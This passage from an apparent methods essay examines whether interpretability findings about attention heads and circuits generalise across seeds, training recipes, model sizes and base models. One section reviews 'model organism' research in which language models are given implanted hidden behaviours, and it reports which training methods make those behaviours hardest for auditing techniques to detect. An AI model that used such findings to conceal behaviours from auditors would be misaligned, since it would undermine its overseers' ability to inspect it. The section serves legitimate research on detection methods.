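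R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(T, T−1)] / (T − 1)

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j.

At all four sizes, strong previous-token attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in their highest scores over training. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

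These correlations probably overstate the agreement a little, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Each early checkpoint also comes about twice as late in training as the one before, so the study can date a head's appearance only to within about a factor of two. Agreement to within a factor of two is still close over a training run of 143,000 steps.

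The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The results for position also changed when Trott scored heads by dividing each token's attention to the previous token by its attention to itself, while the results for timing stayed essentially the same.

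The sample size that the 36 models provide depends on the claim. For a claim about new seeds at one of the four sizes, n is nine, and if all nine runs show the pattern, the lower confidence bound on how common it is is 66%. For a claim about other sizes, n is four, and for a claim about other training data, it is one. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the model uses them for.

The study used a simple mechanism and a narrow population by design. If mechanisms didn't correspond even between seeds of one small model, there would be little hope for general claims about complicated circuits. These choices make the study a favourable case, so its high agreement should not be used as an estimate for other mechanisms.

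### Trends across size

Trott's larger models developed previous-token attention earlier and faster, and reached higher peaks. The peak is a share of attention, so it can't exceed 1 and can't keep rising linearly with model size.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. At many checkpoints of each model, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. The same types of attention heads emerged after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes, and circuits for the same task tended to implement the same algorithm. For example, when the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the heads that copy the correct name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

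Larger models had larger circuits, so the number of components did not carry over. Individual heads changed roles during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits found in small models can be informative about larger ones, and their evidence supports this for simple tasks within this model family.

Their tests of behaviour, which went up to 12 billion parameters, show the risk of extending a trend to larger models. Models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned the name task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it more slowly, at about the pace of the one with 160 million. Tests that stopped at 2.8 billion would have given no reason to expect this.

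Robustness can change with size too. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", where "marinated" is the clue. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads it found were sensitive to the clue's position and part of speech. Some heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept working when the clue moved or changed its grammatical form. The main comparison uses one released model of each size, so some of the difference could come from the seed.

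### How much seeds differ depends on the recipe

It would be convenient to measure the spread between seeds once, in a cheap recipe, and assume the same spread elsewhere. The results of Bali and colleagues argue against this. They trained 26 configurations that varied in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether the network had any layers besides attention. In total this gave 1,210 models. They measured the *stability* of each head in one chosen "anchor" model as follows:

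1. Run 100 prompts through the anchor and a second model trained from another seed, and record how every head distributes its attention.
2. Compute the similarity between the anchor's head and each head in the same layer of the second model, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the similarity of the best match.
4. Repeat with every other model of the same configuration and average the results.

In a configuration with eight layers of eight heads, stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When a head could match any layer of the other model, most best matches still came from a similar depth, though heads in the middle of the network matched neighbouring layers more often. That fits Trott's previous-token heads, which moved between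 neighbouring layers in the smallest model.

Adding weight decay made attention heads clearly more stable across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer networks and in all the attention-only ones, but barely changed prediction error. Two training recipes can therefore perform about equally well and still differ in how much their models vary internally from seed to seed. Both the centre and the width of a confidence interval may have to be estimated again for each recipe.

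The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and taking the best of eight candidates raises the score further. A stability of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

All 49 comparisons for a configuration share one anchor, so an unusual anchor would shift them all. Using each model as the anchor in turn would need no new training. The team could then resample models and drop pairs that match a model with its own copy, as with other measurements on pairs. The trend with depth is cleanest up to eight layers, because the 12-layer models also had a different and larger training corpus, a different tokenizer and only five seeds.

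The *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, appeared more stable across seeds than the heads. But the researchers used different similarity indices for the two, so the size of that difference means little.

### Agreement across seeds but not across recipes

Varying only the seed can make a result look far more general than it is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with *model organisms*, language models trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. Because the behaviour is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability technique finds it.

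Their 61 models each had one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. The team trained them from two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven methods. Six of the methods used one of three kinds of training data (example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers), either with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, "integrated" method built the behaviour into the data for an ordinary later stage of training.

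A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone. The team therefore adjusted training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. In nearly all cases, the rate was within six percentage points of the integrated version's.

They then tested four techniques. Activation oracles describe a model's activations in words. Steering adds the average difference between the trained and original models' activations, and an evaluator looks for clues in the resulting text. The logit lens translates activations into the tokens they make more likely, and the Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for changes between layers.

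The techniques' success varied widely with the training method, and rankings of training methods rarely carried over to another behaviour, technique or base model. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing in unrelated text made detection harder in only two, made it easier in two and changed little in the other four. Earlier work had found that it reliably made detection harder.

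A more consistent pattern was that the integrated method was nearly always among the two hardest to detect with activation oracles and steering. If rankings were random and independent, a given method would be in the bottom two for all three behaviours about 3% of the time, allowing for the two methods the team excluded from the submarine comparisons. This is moderate evidence from three behaviours.

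Copying a behaviour to a different base model also had a large effect. The team trained 96 "student" models on text from models that already had a behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained models and 41.1% of the time in models trained directly.

The contrast with seeds is clearest for the cake models based on OLMo, which Szablewski and colleagues trained with three different data orders for each method. Scores usually barely changed with data order, and even the exceptions varied much less than scores did between methods. A team that had used one method and three data orders would have found similar scores and reported a narrow interval, with no sign that another method could give a very different score.

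That agreement may come partly from a floor effect, since the techniques usually did poorly on the cake behaviour and low scores have little room to vary. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other behaviours. All the reruns also start from the same base model.

### What two base models can show

Two base models are enough to refute a universal claim. If a ranking of training methods holds in OLMo and reverses in Gemma, it doesn't hold for all language models. The reversal has to be larger than the noise between runs, but the team reran training with new data orders only for OLMo. The rankings in the Gemma cake models differed substantially from OLMo's, so a few reruns of those models would strengthen the counterexample.

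The two base models, OLMo and Gemma, differ in architecture, developer, training data and later training, so comparing them can't show whether architecture or something else made their results differ. Both have about a billion parameters, so the comparison also can't show how the results change with scale.

Agreement between two base models would be weak evidence of generality. If a finding holds in both of two independently sampled base models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its prevalence still extends down to 16%. An interval for a mean is also wide, because the t quantile with one degree of freedom is 12.7. If a technique detected a behaviour 30% of the time in one base model and 40% in the other (invented numbers), the 95% t interval for the average over base models would run from −29% to 99%, which covers almost every possible detection rate.

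Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include many ways of constructing model organisms, and they advise against treating the result from any single one as meaningful by itself. For a claim about models in general, the sample size is then the number of base models and training methods, not the number of repeated runs of one combination.

### Objections from practice

One model is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. When Rivière and Trott disable their candidate heads in a Pythia model and its handling of ambiguous words gets worse, the result holds for that model whatever happens with other seeds. It isn't enough to show that transformers in general work this way. The natural next step is to look at more seeds, and Rivière and Trott did so by repeating their analysis of how the heads develop across all the seeds of the smallest model.

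Some researchers need to understand only one model, for example because millions of people use it, and Trott agrees that generalizability is not a concern for them. He argues that even if automated tools could analyse every new model from scratch, a theory of which models resemble each other would still help describe what those tools find. A more practical concern is that someone must first validate the tools on a sample of models, and the results from the model organisms show how badly such a validation can transfer.

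Training a large model from many seeds is prohibitively expensive. Trott concedes that seeds and checkpoints are unavailable for most models, but argues that a question is no less important because it is hard to study. Researchers can use the Pythia seeds, and many questions about position or function don't need checkpoints.

A team with a single large model could also use smaller models to estimate the spread between seeds. If the large model had an effect of 0.40 and the same standard deviation between seeds as the five invented models, a 95% interval for its recipe's average would be 0.40 ± 2.776 × 0.086, or [0.16, 0.64]. This interval is wide and assumes an equal spread at both sizes, which the findings on depth and weight decay make doubtful. Otherwise, the result describes only one model.

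**Publicly available models aren't a random sample.** Trott acknowledges this and adds that commercial and research interests determine which models exist. He compares this to psychology's long overreliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Resampling can't correct this selection bias, just as it couldn't for the 22 published models discussed earlier.

A set of public models could vary more or less than the full range of models that training could produce, but it probably varies less, because developers copy successful recipes from each other and rarely release failed runs. A diverse panel is still useful for finding counterexamples.

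### Stating the scope of an interval

A paper can avoid most of these problems by saying what each interval covers. Li and colleagues do this unusually carefully in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They search published language models for heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt, and an appendix lists the main results with the sampling unit for each interval.

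One result compares the paper's method for selecting heads with a simpler one, for four ways of ordering the symbols. The advantages are 0.006, 0.030, 0.031 and 0.039, but only the last has an interval, from 0.015 to 0.065. That condition shuffles the symbols at random, which produces many different prompts. In the other three, the order is fixed, so there is only one possible prompt for each symbol count. Running the same prompt repeatedly would have given an interval of almost zero width, and the paper instead prints a dash, with a note that this does not mean zero uncertainty.

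The study also reports average results for Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 as point estimates, without intervals across models, and states that it makes no inference across independently pretrained models. It notes that its bootstrap intervals treat the selected heads as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from selecting them. Its main conclusion is that tests with symbols *can* identify heads that also matter for decisions about ordinary sentences, and a few models are enough to support that.

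For the five invented models, a statement of the same kind could read:

> We trained five models from one recipe, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. Removing the strongest previous-token head lowered accuracy on our task by 40 percentage points on average (95% t interval 29 to 51). For one more model from this recipe, the 95% prediction interval is 14 to 66. Both intervals assume normally distributed effects. We did not vary the architecture, training data or model size.
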